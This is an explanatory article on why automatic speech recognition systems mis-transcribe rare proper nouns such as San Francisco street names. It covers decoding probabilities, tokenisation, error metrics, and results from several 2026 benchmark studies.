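# Why speech recognition gets rare names wrong: street names and other proper nouns

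## How does a speech recogniser decide which word it heard?

A speech recogniser turns recorded speech into text. Engineers call this task automatic speech recognition (ASR), and dictation, video captions, voice assistants and the phone lines that take taxi bookings all use it. It makes few mistakes on clear recordings of people reading aloud. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on LibriSpeech, a standard collection of English audiobook recordings, and found error rates between roughly 1.5% and 3.5%.

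Recognisers do much worse on names. In *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That*, Zhou, Bartelds and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models recordings of people saying "I'm on" followed by a San Francisco street name. On average, the models got the street wrong 44% of the time. Even a short sentence such as "I'm on Sloat", referring to the city's Sloat Boulevard, passes through every stage at which a recogniser can get a name wrong.

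### From waveform to features

A microphone produces a series of air-pressure measurements. Whisper, a family of recognisers that OpenAI released in 2022 and researchers still use as a reference point, uses 16,000 measurements per second. If "I'm on Sloat" takes a second and a half to say, the recording contains 24,000 numbers.

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes how Whisper condenses a recording. The software slides a 25-millisecond window across the recording in steps of 10 milliseconds, and at each step it measures the energy in each of 80 frequency bands. The bands are narrower at low pitches, which roughly matches human hearing. This turns the utterance into a grid of about 150 columns, each with 80 values. In "Sloat", the hiss of the "s" appears as energy in the high bands, the vowel as strong energy in the low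 bands, and the final "t" as a short gap followed by a burst. The grid does not mark where "on" stops and "Sloat" begins, or that "Sloat" is a name.

### The classical rule and the pronunciation dictionary

For decades engineers treated the next step as a problem in probability: of all possible texts, choose the one that is most probable given the audio. Bayes' rule splits that quantity in two:

P(text | audio) ∝ P(audio | text) × P(text)

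The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The full rule also divides by P(audio), but this is the same for every candidate text, so it doesn't change which one is most probable.

The acoustic model estimates the first factor, how likely this sound would be if someone had said this text. The language model estimates the second, how likely anyone is to say the text at all, before any sound comes in. Older systems estimated the second factor largely by counting, for example, what fraction of the time "I'm on" is followed by "Sloat" in a large body of text. *End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues, 2023) explains that counts at or near zero make poor estimates, so engineers smooth them with figures for shorter word sequences. The second factor therefore rests on very little evidence when the name is rare.

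As an invented example, suppose the sound fits "Sloat" five times better than the surname "Sloan", but the text "I'm on Sloan" is fifty times more likely than "I'm on Sloat". Multiplying the two factors gives "Sloan" a score ten times higher, even though the acoustic model gave the correct word, "Sloat", the better score. If the sound had fitted "Sloat" a hundred times better, "Sloat" would have scored twice as high as "Sloan". A recogniser can therefore get a rare name right, but it needs a clearer signal than it does for a common word.

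Older systems kept the parts separate. *No Need for a Lexicon?* (Sainath, Prabhavalkar and colleagues, 2017) lists three: an acoustic model that maps features to phonemes (the speech sounds that distinguish one word from another), a hand-made pronunciation dictionary that maps phonemes to words, and a language model that ranks word sequences. Engineers trained the acoustic and language models separately, on different data.

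The system could write only the words in its dictionary. If nobody had entered "Sloat" with its four sounds, the system wrote a similar-sounding word such as "slow" or "slot" instead, however clearly the caller spoke. Engineers called words missing from the dictionary "out-of-vocabulary". The remedy was obvious and required no new recordings. Engineers added the word to the dictionary and gave the language model some text that contained it.

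### One network from sound to spelling

Most current recognisers are end-to-end models, in which a single neural network is trained to map audio directly to text, without a pronunciation dictionary. In Whisper and related models, the network has two parts.

The encoder turns the grid of features into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), one for every 20 milliseconds of audio. Each vector draws on the rest of the recording, so the one for the vowel of "Sloat" also carries information about the consonants around it. The decoder then writes the text a piece at a time. At each step it uses the encoder's vectors and the pieces already written to score every piece in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The recogniser in *OWSM-Biasing* (Sudo, Fujita and colleagues, 2025) has a vocabulary of 5,000 pieces and builds on OWSM, an open reproduction of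 Whisper.

The pieces are subword tokens, fragments of words. A common way to make them, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters and repeatedly joins the neighbouring pair that is most frequent in a body of text. Frequent words end up whole and rare ones stay in bits: Sudo and colleagues give "alligator" as "all", "ig", "at", "or". "Sloat" might come out as "Sl" and "oat". Its probability is then a product:

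P("Sloat" | audio, "I'm on") = P("Sl" | audio, "I'm on") × P("oat" | audio, "I'm on Sl")

Because the vocabulary includes single characters, the network can spell any name, and the old out-of-vocabulary problem disappears. But it may still miss a name if the name's fragments score too low against the alternatives at any step. Recognisers usually use beam search, which keeps only a handful of the best partial texts at each step; Sainath and colleagues mention eight as typical. If the search drops "Sl", it can't go on to add "oat" and complete "Sloat".

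A recogniser that spells freely can also write words that don't exist. In one LibriSpeech sentence that Sudo and colleagues quote, the smaller OWSM model wrote "allicator" for "alligator" and "brammel" for "brahman". An older system, limited to its dictionary, would have written real words there, though not necessarily the right ones.

Sainath and colleagues at Google tested how much a hand-made pronunciation dictionary helps. They trained two versions of the same network on about 12,500 hours of English voice-search queries. One version output letters, and the other output phonemes, which the dictionary and a separate language model then turned into words. With the better of the two network designs they tried, the letter version had a lower word error rate overall (8.0% against 8.6%), but the phoneme version did better on proper nouns and rare words. For example, the letter version transcribed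 "Head Start Ronkonkoma New York" as "Head Start on Concord New York" and left the h off "Lindbergh".

These are a few selected examples rather than a count. The language model was also trained on a billion words of text, so it is hard to say whether the dictionary or the text corrected "Ronkonkoma". The dictionary also caused errors. In a second test, on five other varieties of English, the phoneme version did worse on every one and turned "Chris Moyles" into "Chris Miles".

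### The learned text expectation

Merging the parts did not remove P(text). The decoder predicts each token partly from the tokens it has already written, so it learns from its training transcripts which tokens tend to follow which. *Internal Language Model Training for Domain-Adaptive End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2021) calls this an internal language model, which the network learns implicitly from pairs of audio and transcript. Radford and colleagues similarly call Whisper's decoder an "audio-conditional language model".

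Researchers can estimate the recogniser's expectation by removing the sound. *Residual Language Model for End-to-end Speech Recognition* (2022) describes the common method, which is to replace the encoder's output with zeros and run the decoder alone. The decoder then produces probabilities for the next token without any audio. *Internal Language Model Estimation for Domain-Adaptive End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2020) describes a version for the transducer, another end-to-end design, in which a separate small network processes the text so far. Both methods give an approximation because nobody can compute the expectation exactly, and according to the 2022 paper, the estimate becomes unpredictable on speech unlike the training data.

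With an estimate in hand, engineers can turn Bayes' rule around:

P(audio | text) ∝ P(text | audio) / P(text)

Dividing out the learned text expectation leaves something close to the old acoustic model. As Prabhavalkar and colleagues describe, engineers can then put in a different language model, trained on text from the field where the recogniser will work, and accuracy there goes up. In logarithms, where division becomes subtraction, each candidate text gets the score

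log P(text | audio) − a · log P_learned(text) + b · log P_new(text)

with the weights a and b set by trial. A taxi firm could in principle supply text full of street names this way.

The expectation sometimes shows in a transcript. While developing Whisper, Radford and colleagues noticed that early versions wrote plausible but almost always wrong names for the people speaking. Many transcripts on the internet label each speaker, so the network had learned to put a name there, although the audio seldom reveals which one. A short round of fine-tuning (further training on a small, specific set of examples) on transcripts without speaker labels stopped this. Ginjala and colleagues report a similar error with no name in it. A speaker with an Indian accent said "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys", and Whisper-large-v3 wrote "perhaps we should just go and see what happens". The two sentences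 sound somewhat alike, and the second is far more ordinary.

A recogniser can still get rare names wrong when it has almost no expectation of what the text should say. Wav2Vec2, a model from the company now called Meta, works this way in its basic form, picking a letter for each slice of audio without reference to the letters it picked before. *Benchmarking Akan ASR Models Across Domain-Specific Datasets* (2025), on a language of Ghana, compares it with Whisper on the biblical name "Nebukadnezar". Whisper wrote "Neburankan" and Wav2Vec2 wrote "NebukaX". Both are wrong, but a reader is more likely to notice the error in "NebukaX".

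One name is weak evidence, and on ordinary speech a recogniser may make more mistakes if it has no expectation of which words are likely. In tests by Ginjala and colleagues, Wav2Vec2 got 1.79% of words wrong on LibriSpeech but 32.15% wrong on recordings that Americans made on their phones. Whisper-large-v3 got 7.79% wrong on the same phone recordings. However, the two models also differed in their training data. Wav2Vec2 had learned to transcribe from 960 hours of audiobooks, while Whisper had learned from far more speech, and more varied speech. Ginjala and colleagues attribute the jump in Wav2Vec2's errors to the mismatch between its training audio and the phone recordings.

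### Whisper-type models, commercial services and audio language models

Most of the evidence on names comes from three kinds of recogniser. The first is the Whisper-type encoder-decoder, described above. The original Whisper models have between 39 million and 1.55 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and OpenAI trained them on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet. The models' estimates of which text is likely come from those transcripts. Anyone can download the models, so researchers can fine-tune them or study their internal workings.

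Commercial services take a customer's audio and return text. Zhou and colleagues tested seven models from the company Deepgram, including versions for phone calls, and two from Google's Chirp series. They list the size of every Deepgram model as unknown. By testing such services, researchers can measure how often a name is transcribed wrongly, but they can learn much less about why.

An audio language model joins an audio encoder to a large language model already trained on a huge body of text. Examples are Microsoft's Phi-4-multimodal, which Zhou and colleagues included in their study, and Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR. Such large text collections contain many more names than speech transcripts do, so the model's expectations from text could in principle help with names as well as hurt. Many of these models also accept written instructions, which can include a list of names the user expects to come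 up.

The boundaries between types of recogniser are not sharp. *ContextASR-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) classes one recogniser that contains a large language model as conventional because it cannot follow instructions.

### Writing a name and tagging it

Researchers call names "named entities", and "named entity recognition" usually means marking which words in a text are names, and of what type, rather than transcribing them correctly. *Information Extraction from Broadcast News* describes the straightforward way to find names in speech, in which a recogniser transcribes the audio and a second program then tags the transcript.

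*Named Entity Recognition for Address Extraction in Speech-to-Text Transcriptions Using Synthetic Data* (2024) deals with the second step. Its program marks streets, house numbers and municipalities in Slovak transcripts. It reached an accuracy of 93.06%, and its most common mistake was to label a municipality as a street. That accuracy measures only the labels, so a tagger can be correct in marking "Sloan" as a street even if the recogniser wrote it in place of "Sloat" and the taxi goes to the wrong address.

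### Scoring a transcript

The standard measure for the first step is word error rate (WER). A program lines up the transcript with the words actually spoken and counts the substituted, inserted and deleted words, S, I and D. With T words spoken,

WER = (S + I + D) / T

Every word has the same weight. If one word in fifty is a name, a recogniser can miss every name and still report a WER of 2%, so researchers who care about names use narrower measures. Take an invented example. A caller says:

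"Take Alemany and Junipero Serra Boulevard to Sloat near the gnarled eucalyptus"

and the recogniser writes:

"Take Alemani and Junipero Sierra Boulevard to Sloan near the gnarled eucalyptus"

| Measure | What it counts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| WER | 3 wrong words out of 12 | 25% |
| Rare-word error rate (B-WER) | 3 wrong out of the 6 words on a list of rare words (Alemany, Junipero, Serra, Sloat, gnarled, eucalyptus) | 50% |
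| NE-WER | 3 wrong out of the 5 words inside names | 60% |
| Name error rate, sound-alike spellings accepted | 2 wrong names out of 3 | 67% |
| NE-FNR | 3 names out of 3 not written exactly | 100% |

The name error rate uses a rule from Zhou and colleagues, who count a misspelled street name as correct if it would sound the same as the real name, such as "Ceasar" for "Cesar". They checked the transcripts by hand and listed 12 such variants. Under the same rule, "Alemani" also counts as correct.

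B-WER comes from research on name lists, and the B stands for "biasing". The list in Sudo and colleagues' tests is based on how often words occur in the training data, so it includes "alligator" and "verdict" as well as names. *Contextual Biasing for ASR in Speech LLM with Common Word Cues* (2026) reports B-WER alongside U-WER, the error rate on all the other words, which shows whether a gain on the listed words has made recognition of the others worse.

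Wang and colleagues use the two NE measures together. NE-FNR is 1 − H/N, where N is the number of names spoken and H is the number the recogniser wrote exactly, so "Alemani" counts as a miss. NE-WER gives partial credit, but only to names of three or more words. When the scoring program looks for a name of n words in the transcript, it allows at most ⌈n/2⌉ − 1 errors, where the brackets mean rounding up. "Junipero Sierra Boulevard" has three words and one error, so it still counts as an attempt at the right name, with two words correct. The program allows no errors in a name of one or two words, and many street names are that short.

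## How often do current systems get names wrong?

In tests from 2026, error rates for names ranged from about 5% to about 76%. The rate depended on which names people said, who said them and how much other speech surrounded the name. Error rates were at the high end for street names in very short sentences.

### Two sets of street names

Zhou and colleagues built their main test, SF Streets, from 29 boulevards in San Francisco. They chose boulevards because these are major roads that people often mention when asking for directions. Fourteen have one-word names, such as Turk and O'Shaughnessy, and fifteen have two-word names, such as Twin Peaks and Junipero Serra. The recordings omit the word "Boulevard" because local signs and postal addresses usually leave it out.

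Seventy-eight people in the United States read each of the 29 names aloud once, after the words "I'm on". The researchers ran the resulting 2,262 recordings through 15 models from OpenAI, Deepgram, Google and Microsoft. The speakers came from Prolific, a website for recruiting paid research participants, according to the page for the public dataset, *sf_streets*. They didn't have to live in San Francisco, and they read the names instead of recalling them, so some had probably never heard anyone say "Arguello" or "Sloat". A taxi firm's real callers mostly know how to say their own street's name, but they may be calling from a noisy pavement.

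The 15 models got 44% of the names wrong on average, even though the scoring accepted sound-alike spellings such as "Servantes" for Cervantes and "Bayshore" for Bay Shore. Nearly half of the models came from Deepgram, so the average is weighted towards that company's products. Whisper-Large, the biggest of OpenAI's downloadable models, got 27% of the names wrong.

The same researchers also published a lower average error rate, 39%, for the same 78 speakers, 2,262 recordings and 15 models. It appears in *How speech models fail where it matters the most* (2026), a blog post on the site of Together AI, a company that hosts AI models. Neither the paper nor the post explains the difference. It can't come from averaging over speakers, names or recordings, because every speaker recorded every name and all three methods give the same result. Perhaps the researchers accepted more spellings in one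 count than in the other, or gave equal weight to groups of speakers that differ in size when calculating one of the figures. If both are plain averages, about 1,700 more of the 33,930 transcripts were counted as correct for the lower figure. It is safer to say that the models got around two names in five wrong than to rely on either figure.

Anyone who repeats the test will get a slightly different number again, because the speakers differ. Some participants did not want their recordings released, so the public version has 92 speakers, 47 from the original study and 45 new ones.

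The second test, US Streets, is larger and much harder. It has 3,600 recordings with street names from 12 major American cities. The sentences also vary more, because Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 openings, such as "Can you pick me up at" and "My place is near". Whisper models of different sizes got only about 24% of the street names right.

Many of the names are obscure, such as Prindiville in Chicago and Dahlonega in Jacksonville. But part of the 76% error may come from the list of names. Some entries look like city database abbreviations that no passenger would say, such as "LSD Fort Dearborn" and "Kennedy Jackson BL" in Chicago. The published list of accepted spellings also covers only the San Francisco names. If the researchers compared the other cities' names letter by letter, "Lehman" for Lehmann counted as an error, although the two sound the same. The true rate of misheard names in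 US Streets is probably somewhat below 76%, but nobody has worked out by how much.

### How word error rate hides the names

Recognisers with error rates like these can still score very well on general tests. Artificial Analysis' *AA-WER v2.0* (2026), for example, combines requests to voice assistants with parliamentary speeches and company earnings calls. The Decoder's *ElevenLabs and Google dominate Artificial Analysis' updated speech-to-text benchmark* reports a WER of 2.3% for the best system, ElevenLabs' Scribe v2, and 4.2% for Whisper Large v3.

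Simple arithmetic explains most of the contrast. The names' contribution to WER is

points added to WER = (share of all words that belong to names) × (share of those words that are wrong)

Suppose a recogniser gets 27% of names wrong and everything else right. In "I'm on Sloat", the name is one word in three, so the names add 27% ÷ 3 = 9 points to WER. That is already a third of the real failure rate, in a sentence that contains almost nothing but the name. In ordinary text the names nearly vanish:

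| Share of words that belong to names | Share of name words wrong | Points added to WER |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 27% | 9 |
| 1 in 10 | 27% | 2.7 |
| 1 in 50 | 27% | 0.5 |
| 1 in 50 | 100% | 2 |

WER can fall even when errors on names increase. Modulate, a company that has published a dataset for measuring accuracy on names, warns of this. The company has products to sell, but the arithmetic supports its warning. In a recording of 1,000 words, 20 of them names, an old model might make 50 errors on ordinary words and 4 on names, while a new model makes 40 and 8. WER would improve from 5.4% to 4.8%, although errors on names had doubled.

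Zhou and colleagues compare Whisper-Large's 27% error rate on street names with an overall word error rate (WER) of 14%. They don't say which recordings the 14% comes from. Together AI calls it a "general" WER, which suggests ordinary speech, but the figure is high for that. Whisper Large v3 scored 4.2% in the Artificial Analysis test, and Ginjala and colleagues measured 7.79% on Americans' phone recordings.

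The 14% may instead be the WER on the street recordings. The 29 prompts contain 102 words, 44 of them in names. If Whisper-Large misses one-word and two-word names equally often, and gets one or both words of a failed two-word name wrong, errors on names add 8 to 12 points to the WER. A few errors on "I'm on" would bring the total close to 14%, as would harmless spelling differences. A WER program counts "Bayshore" for "Bay Shore" as two errors (one wrong word and one missing word), while the researchers' own scoring accepts it. This is a guess, and Whisper can also reach 14% on difficult general speech. If the guess is right, the 14% and the 27% are two ways of scoring the same recordings, and comparing them doesn't show that Whisper does worse on streets than on other speech. Evidence for that has to come from other figures, such as the 4.2% above.

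### Names in conversation

People usually say names in the middle of longer speech. *Beyond WER* (Husain, Pandey and Singh, 2026) tested how well systems transcribe such names, using roughly 2,000 utterances per region from learners of English in India, Indonesia and Latin America who were practising conversation in an app. The three researchers work for Stimuler, the company that makes the app. They counted a name as correct only if the transcript contained it exactly, ignoring capitalisation.

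| System | Region | WER | Names missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | India | 9.6% | 21% |
| Whisper | Indonesia | 12.7% | 21% |
| Whisper | Latin America | 16.4% | 23% |
| AssemblyAI Universal-3-Pro | India | 7.2% | 21% |
| AssemblyAI Universal-3-Pro | Indonesia | 9.9% | 19% |
| AssemblyAI Universal-3-Pro | Latin America | 13.0% | 21% |
| Parakeet (110 million parameters) | India | 13.0% | 46% |
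| Parakeet (110 million parameters) | Indonesia | 18.2% | 45% |
| Parakeet (110 million parameters) | Latin America | 21.1% | 46% |

The better systems missed about one name in five, and Parakeet, a small model that Stimuler had been using in its app, missed nearly half. The rate of missed names hardly differed between regions. AssemblyAI's WER was almost twice as high for the Latin American speakers as for the Indian ones, yet it missed the same share of names. Whatever made the Latin American recordings harder seems to have mainly affected other words. The Latin American speakers may also have mentioned easier names, such as more international ones.

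The transcripts this study treated as correct came from another AI model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a person checked only 750 of them. If Gemini misspelled the name of a band or a local dish, a recogniser that got it right was marked wrong, and one that made the same mistake was marked right. The comparison between systems is probably more reliable than the exact rate.

Names were also infrequent in this material, appearing in only 24–28% of utterances in an ordinary sample from the app. A user could talk for a while before running into a problem, which may partly explain why a product with a 45% failure rate on names could stay in use.

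### Dictation, where names did almost as well as other words

*Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, November 2026) suggests the opposite. In October and early November, the researchers streamed 106 scripted English messages to eleven recognisers. The messages imitate emails, chats, notes and instructions to AI assistants. One team member read them all, 73 in a quiet room, 17 with a fan running and 16 in a whisper. The results have thirteen rows because the researchers also ran two of the recognisers with a setting that removes "um" and repeated words.

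Only 183 of the 10,776 words belonged to names, or 1.7%. Over all the recordings, each system wrote names correctly less often than other words, but the differences were mostly small:

| System | Name words correct | Other words correct | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepgram Nova-3 | 81.4% | 91.1% | 9.7 (3.3 to 16.7) |
| Whisper Large V3 | 88.0% | 94.5% | 6.5 (1.1 to 12.9) |
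| OpenAI GPT-Live-Transcribe | 90.2% | 95.7% | 5.6 (1.5 to 10.8) |
| AssemblyAI Universal-3.6 Pro | 92.3% | 93.0% | 0.7 (−4.2 to 6.0) |
| Gemini, with clean-up on | 95.1% | 96.8% | 1.7 (−1.4 to 5.6) |

With thirteen comparisons, a few will look convincing by chance. After a standard correction for this, only Deepgram's gap remained clear. The researchers had not used Deepgram's option for supplying special vocabulary. By the formula above, even a gap of 9.7 points adds less than 0.2 points to Deepgram's WER.

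In the quiet-room recordings alone, no system had a clear gap between names and other words. Whisper's gap fell from 6.5 points to under 2. Much of the trouble with names came from the recordings with a fan or whispered speech. However, the quiet recordings contain only 123 name words, and the interval for Deepgram's gap there runs from −0.4 to 14.7 points. The study is therefore too small to show that names are as easy as other words, but it does make it unlikely that these systems miss two in five names of this kind.

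Error rates may depend heavily on the kind of name. Mansoor and colleagues give two examples, "send it to Maria" and "post it in Notion". Maria is among the most common first names in the world, and Notion is a popular note-taking app whose name is also an ordinary English word. Both words probably appear many times in a recogniser's training data. If recognisers make few errors on names like these, then being a name is not enough to make a word hard to recognise.

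Other differences between the studies could also explain the result. The dictated messages average about 100 words, which gives a recogniser far more context than "I'm on". One person read all the messages, while 78 people with varied first languages read the street names. The systems tested on the messages were also newer, and the scoring counted each word of a name separately, so "Junipero Sierra" would get half a point for its one correct word. Familiarity is a plausible cause, but testing it would require keeping the speaker and the sentence the same and changing only the name, which Mansoor and colleagues did not do. They work for a company that makes dictation software and is developing its own recogniser. The company also does business with some of the providers in the test, although none of those providers funded the study.

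Names are hard to pick out for scoring because capital letters are an unreliable guide. The US standards agency NIST used case-sensitive scoring as a stand-in for accuracy on names in a 2021 competition, according to Speech Technology's *The Proper Noun Problem in Speech Recognition*. But in the dictated messages that Mansoor and colleagues studied, only 156 of the 327 words capitalized mid-sentence belonged to names. The rest included days, months, job titles and acronyms. The researchers therefore had a language model label each word according to a written rule.

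### Meetings

In *OSynth* (October 2026), Porada, Tripathi and colleagues started from the errors in meeting transcripts and asked what kinds of words were wrong. The researchers work for Otter.ai, which sells software that takes notes in meetings. They used language models to write the meetings of invented organisations and a speech synthesiser to voice them. Given only the audio, a system built from OpenAI models got 16.2% of words wrong, and one built from Gemini models got 9.9% wrong.

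The OpenAI system's errors fell into six classes. Three of these (names, numbers and dates, and technical terms) made up about two thirds of the stretches of text that differed from the script. In one meeting, the system transcribed the product name "ArcBus" as "ARC plus", and the supplier Sonitec appeared in the summary as "Sony Tech".

Names alone must account for less than two thirds, but Porada and colleagues don't say how much less. The figure also doesn't measure how often the system missed a name. In the dictation study, names made up only 3–5% of the wrong words, partly because the dictations contained so few names. Suppose names are 2% of all words, and a recogniser gets 20% of names wrong but only 5% of other words. Its error rate is four times as high for names, yet names make up just 7.5% of its errors.

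The meetings were full of invented product names, codes and unfamiliar surnames, which probably raised the share of errors in those classes. The synthetic voices speak more evenly than people do, which may have made the ordinary words easier to recognize. The finding fits the idea that new or rare names cause most errors, but the proportions could be quite different in real meetings.

*A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition* (2026) examined spontaneous conversational speech by young British men and found that an open-source recogniser's accuracy on names varied. The paper concludes that users can't necessarily predict which names the recogniser will get right. It warns about using the recogniser in policing and healthcare, where names of people, places and drugs come up often.

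### Whisper across the tests

Most of these studies included Whisper, so comparing its results across them gives some idea of how much the test material affects accuracy within one family of recognisers.

| Test | What people said | Whisper's error on names |
|---|---|---|
| Mansoor and colleagues | Scripted messages of about 100 words | 12% of name words |
| Husain and colleagues | Conversation practice by learners of English | 21–23% |
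| Zhou and colleagues, SF Streets | "I'm on" and a San Francisco boulevard | 27% |
| Zhou and colleagues, US Streets | A short request and a street in one of 12 cities | about 76% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the top one counts words, the two middle ones count whole names, and the bottom one covers several sizes of Whisper, including small ones. Still, a sixfold difference is too large for scoring alone to explain. A single "name error rate" for Whisper or any other recogniser would mean little without a description of the names.

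### The newest systems

The tests from autumn 2026 include recognisers that did not exist when Zhou and colleagues published in February, but none repeats the street-name test. The closest is *VoiceCodeBench* (Baumgartner, Tai and colleagues, 2026), which tested 19 configurations of current systems on 300 recordings of people dictating workplace messages. Besimple AI, the company that made the test, had 85 people read scripts containing 1,482 items that software would need transcribed exactly, such as order numbers, web addresses, amounts of money and postal addresses.

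The systems did badly on postal addresses. Of the 40 addresses, the median system got 55% right, the worst 27.5% and the best 77.5%. An address counted as correct only if the checker could recover all of it from the transcript, so a wrong house number made it incorrect just as a wrong street name did. The test therefore gives no separate error rate for street names, but it suggests that callers still can't rely on recent systems to get a dictated address right. The set contains only 18 names of people or teams, too few to say much about those.

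Baumgartner and colleagues also found that WER was only weakly related to how many items a system got exactly right. AssemblyAI's Universal-3 Pro had the lowest WER, 4.3%, but came twelfth for exact items, with 84.5% correct. OpenAI's gpt-live-transcribe came first, with 91.8%, although its WER was 5.9%. Over all 19 configurations, the rank correlation between WER and exact items was −0.28, where −1 would mean that the system with the lower WER always recovered more items and 0 would mean no relation.

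That number is not robust, since the correlation was −0.73, which is fairly strong, in the first version of the paper, which used 12 configurations and calculated WER differently. Most of the items were codes and numbers, where a missing dash or dot can be an error, so the result may not carry over to names. The table from Husain and colleagues is better evidence about names, because Whisper and AssemblyAI missed similar shares of them despite having quite different WERs.

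Systems are less likely to get a whole recording right when it contains more items, even if they recover the same share of items, and this applies to any task with several names. On recordings with 3 items, the systems recovered 83.6% of the items and got everything right in 63.5% of cases. With 7 or 8 items, they recovered about the same share, 84.8%, but got everything right in only 41.4% of cases. Similarly, a recogniser that writes 90% of names correctly will get at least one wrong in 27% of messages that mention three people, if its errors are independent.

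### How well would people do?

Nobody seems to have measured how well human listeners write down these street names without knowing them in advance, so the 44% error rate is hard to judge. If a San Franciscan missed 5% of the names in the same clips, most of the errors would be due to the recognisers, but if that listener missed 30%, much of the problem would lie in the recordings, for instance because a participant guessed a name's pronunciation and got it wrong.

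Zhou and colleagues checked the recordings by hand, but apparently with the intended name in front of them. Agreeing that a clip could be "Teresita" is much easier than coming up with the name from the sound. Correct transcripts in other studies have a similar weakness as a measure of human hearing. In *Measuring the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Solutions* (2024), two people corrected each Whisper transcript by hand and researched the spelling of names and technical terms. This produced a good reference text, but it doesn't show how well they would have done from the audio alone.

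There are signs that unprompted people would make many mistakes. Husain and colleagues first used professional transcribers, but switched to Gemini after finding that transcribers who did not know the speaker's culture got local foods, bands and cultural references wrong. They don't report how often this happened.

Researchers run proper listening tests on other kinds of speech. For *Too Good to Be True* (2026), 20 people transcribed recordings with background noise, some of them cleaned up by software. They could replay a clip and mark words they didn't understand. But the clips lasted 11 seconds on average and contained several full sentences, and the researchers were studying noise, not names.

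Whisper-Large transcribed 73% of the San Francisco names correctly, so unless it was often lucky, at least 73% of the clips contain enough information to identify the street, and at most 27% don't. The average model missed 44% of the names, so at least 17 percentage points of its errors were mistakes that an existing model avoided.

A fair test of human listeners would be easy to run. Researchers could play the public clips to two groups, one that knows San Francisco and one that doesn't, have both write down what they hear, and apply the same lenient spelling rule. The difference between the groups would show how much knowing the city's streets helps. A human dispatcher usually has that knowledge, a map, and the chance to ask the caller to repeat the name, while the recognisers in SF Streets had only a second or two of sound.

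## Are names missed because they are rare in the training data?

Rarity probably causes a large share of the errors on unfamiliar names. Adding recordings of a word that was missing from a recogniser's training data removes most of the extra errors, although the word's spelling and pronunciation stay the same. However, the clearest experiments used technical terms from lectures and words that had just entered the news, not street names. Zhou and colleagues offer rarity only as a hypothesis for their San Francisco results, alongside the names' foreign and historical origins, which could cause errors even if the names were common.

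### How word frequencies are distributed

A few words make up most of any text, and a huge number of words hardly ever occur. Koch, Zeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing and Dissecting Denoising Language Models for Speech Recognition*, counted the words in LibriSpeech's transcripts and in the much larger collection of book text that comes with it. They then divided the words into three groups by frequency:

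| Group | Different words | Share of running text | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 83 | 50% | the, and, of |
| Medium | 59,244 | 49% | before, gyroscope, Cordie |
| Rare | 913,464 | 1% | Peschiera, Schulberg's, Kerstall |

The book text has about 40 million sentences averaging 17 to 20 words, or 700 to 800 million words. One percent of that, divided among 913,464 rare words, is about eight occurrences each. The audio transcripts are about 1/85 as long as the book text. If rare words are spread equally thinly there, at least nine in ten never occur in the audio.

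Many of these words are names. Koch and colleagues used a part-of-speech tagging program, which labelled 59% of the distinct words as proper nouns. The program makes mistakes, but a high figure is plausible because a novelist can use new surnames and village names in every book while reusing common words like "before" and "town".

Street names probably follow the same pattern, with a few very common names and many rare ones, such as "Sloat". OpenAI has not released Whisper's training transcripts, so nobody outside the company can check how often "Sloat" occurs in them. Researchers therefore estimate rarity from other text.

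### Two ways in which rarity can cause an error

The recogniser may expect the word too little, as with "Sloat" and "Sloan" earlier. In another invented example, the audio fits "Sloat" 20 times as well as "slope". But "slope" is 1,000 times as common in the training text. If these are the only two candidates, the probability of "Sloat" is

(20 × 1) / (20 × 1 + 1 × 1,000) = 20 / 1,020 ≈ 2%

and the recogniser writes "slope". The audio would have to fit "Sloat" more than 1,000 times as well for the street to win. A real recogniser also takes the words "I'm on" into account, which would change the ratio of 1,000 to 1, though not necessarily enough.

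The recogniser may also have had too few examples to learn how the word's sound maps to its spelling. During training, software adjusts the network's parameters so that, given a recording, the correct next fragment of its transcript becomes more probable. This happens thousands of times for "slope", with many voices, accents and microphones, but it may never happen for "Sloat". The network can still draw on "float" and "boat", but the same sounds could also spell "Slote", and no training example shows which spelling is right. This would make the figure of 20 in the calculation too low.

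Suppose more recordings of "Sloat" raised its audio score from 20 to 2,000. The street's probability would then be 2,000 / 3,000, or 67%. It would also be 67% if the audio score stayed at 20 and "Sloat" were a hundred times as common in the text. So researchers can't tell from a wrong transcript which of the two problems caused it. To find out, they have to change either the recordings or the text and keep the other the same.

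### Error rates for common and rare words

In *Measuring the Verifier's Floor*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) measured how often recognisers miss common and rare words in recordings of people. Engineers often test a speech synthesiser by running its output through a recogniser, and the study's main aim was to find out how many of the apparent mistakes came from the recogniser.

Three recognisers (OWSM, a recent version of Whisper, and Wav2Vec2) transcribed 500 sentences from LibriSpeech and 200 recordings from FLEURS. Both are collections of sentences read aloud, but FLEURS contains more names and numbers. The frequencies come from general text and use a logarithmic scale on which each point means a tenfold difference (*FreqBLiMP*, 2026). The table converts the scale into plain counts.

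| Frequency in general text | LibriSpeech: OWSM missed | LibriSpeech: all three missed | FLEURS: OWSM missed | FLEURS: all three missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common (at least once in 32,000 words) | 1.5% | 0.5% | 3.2% | 1.3% |
| Middling (down to once in 320,000) | 4.7% | 1.4% | 7.8% | 3.2% |
| Rare (down to once in 3.2 million) | 8.9% | 4.3% | 27.0% | 11.9% |
| Very rare (less than that) | 32.9% | 21.6% | 66.7% | 41.7% |

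OWSM missed very rare LibriSpeech words about 20 times as often as common ones. The other two recognisers, Whisper and Wav2Vec2, did about as badly, missing 31.8% and 30.3% of the very rare words. The top FLEURS figure is less certain because those recordings contained only 60 very rare words, compared with 380 in the LibriSpeech sentences.

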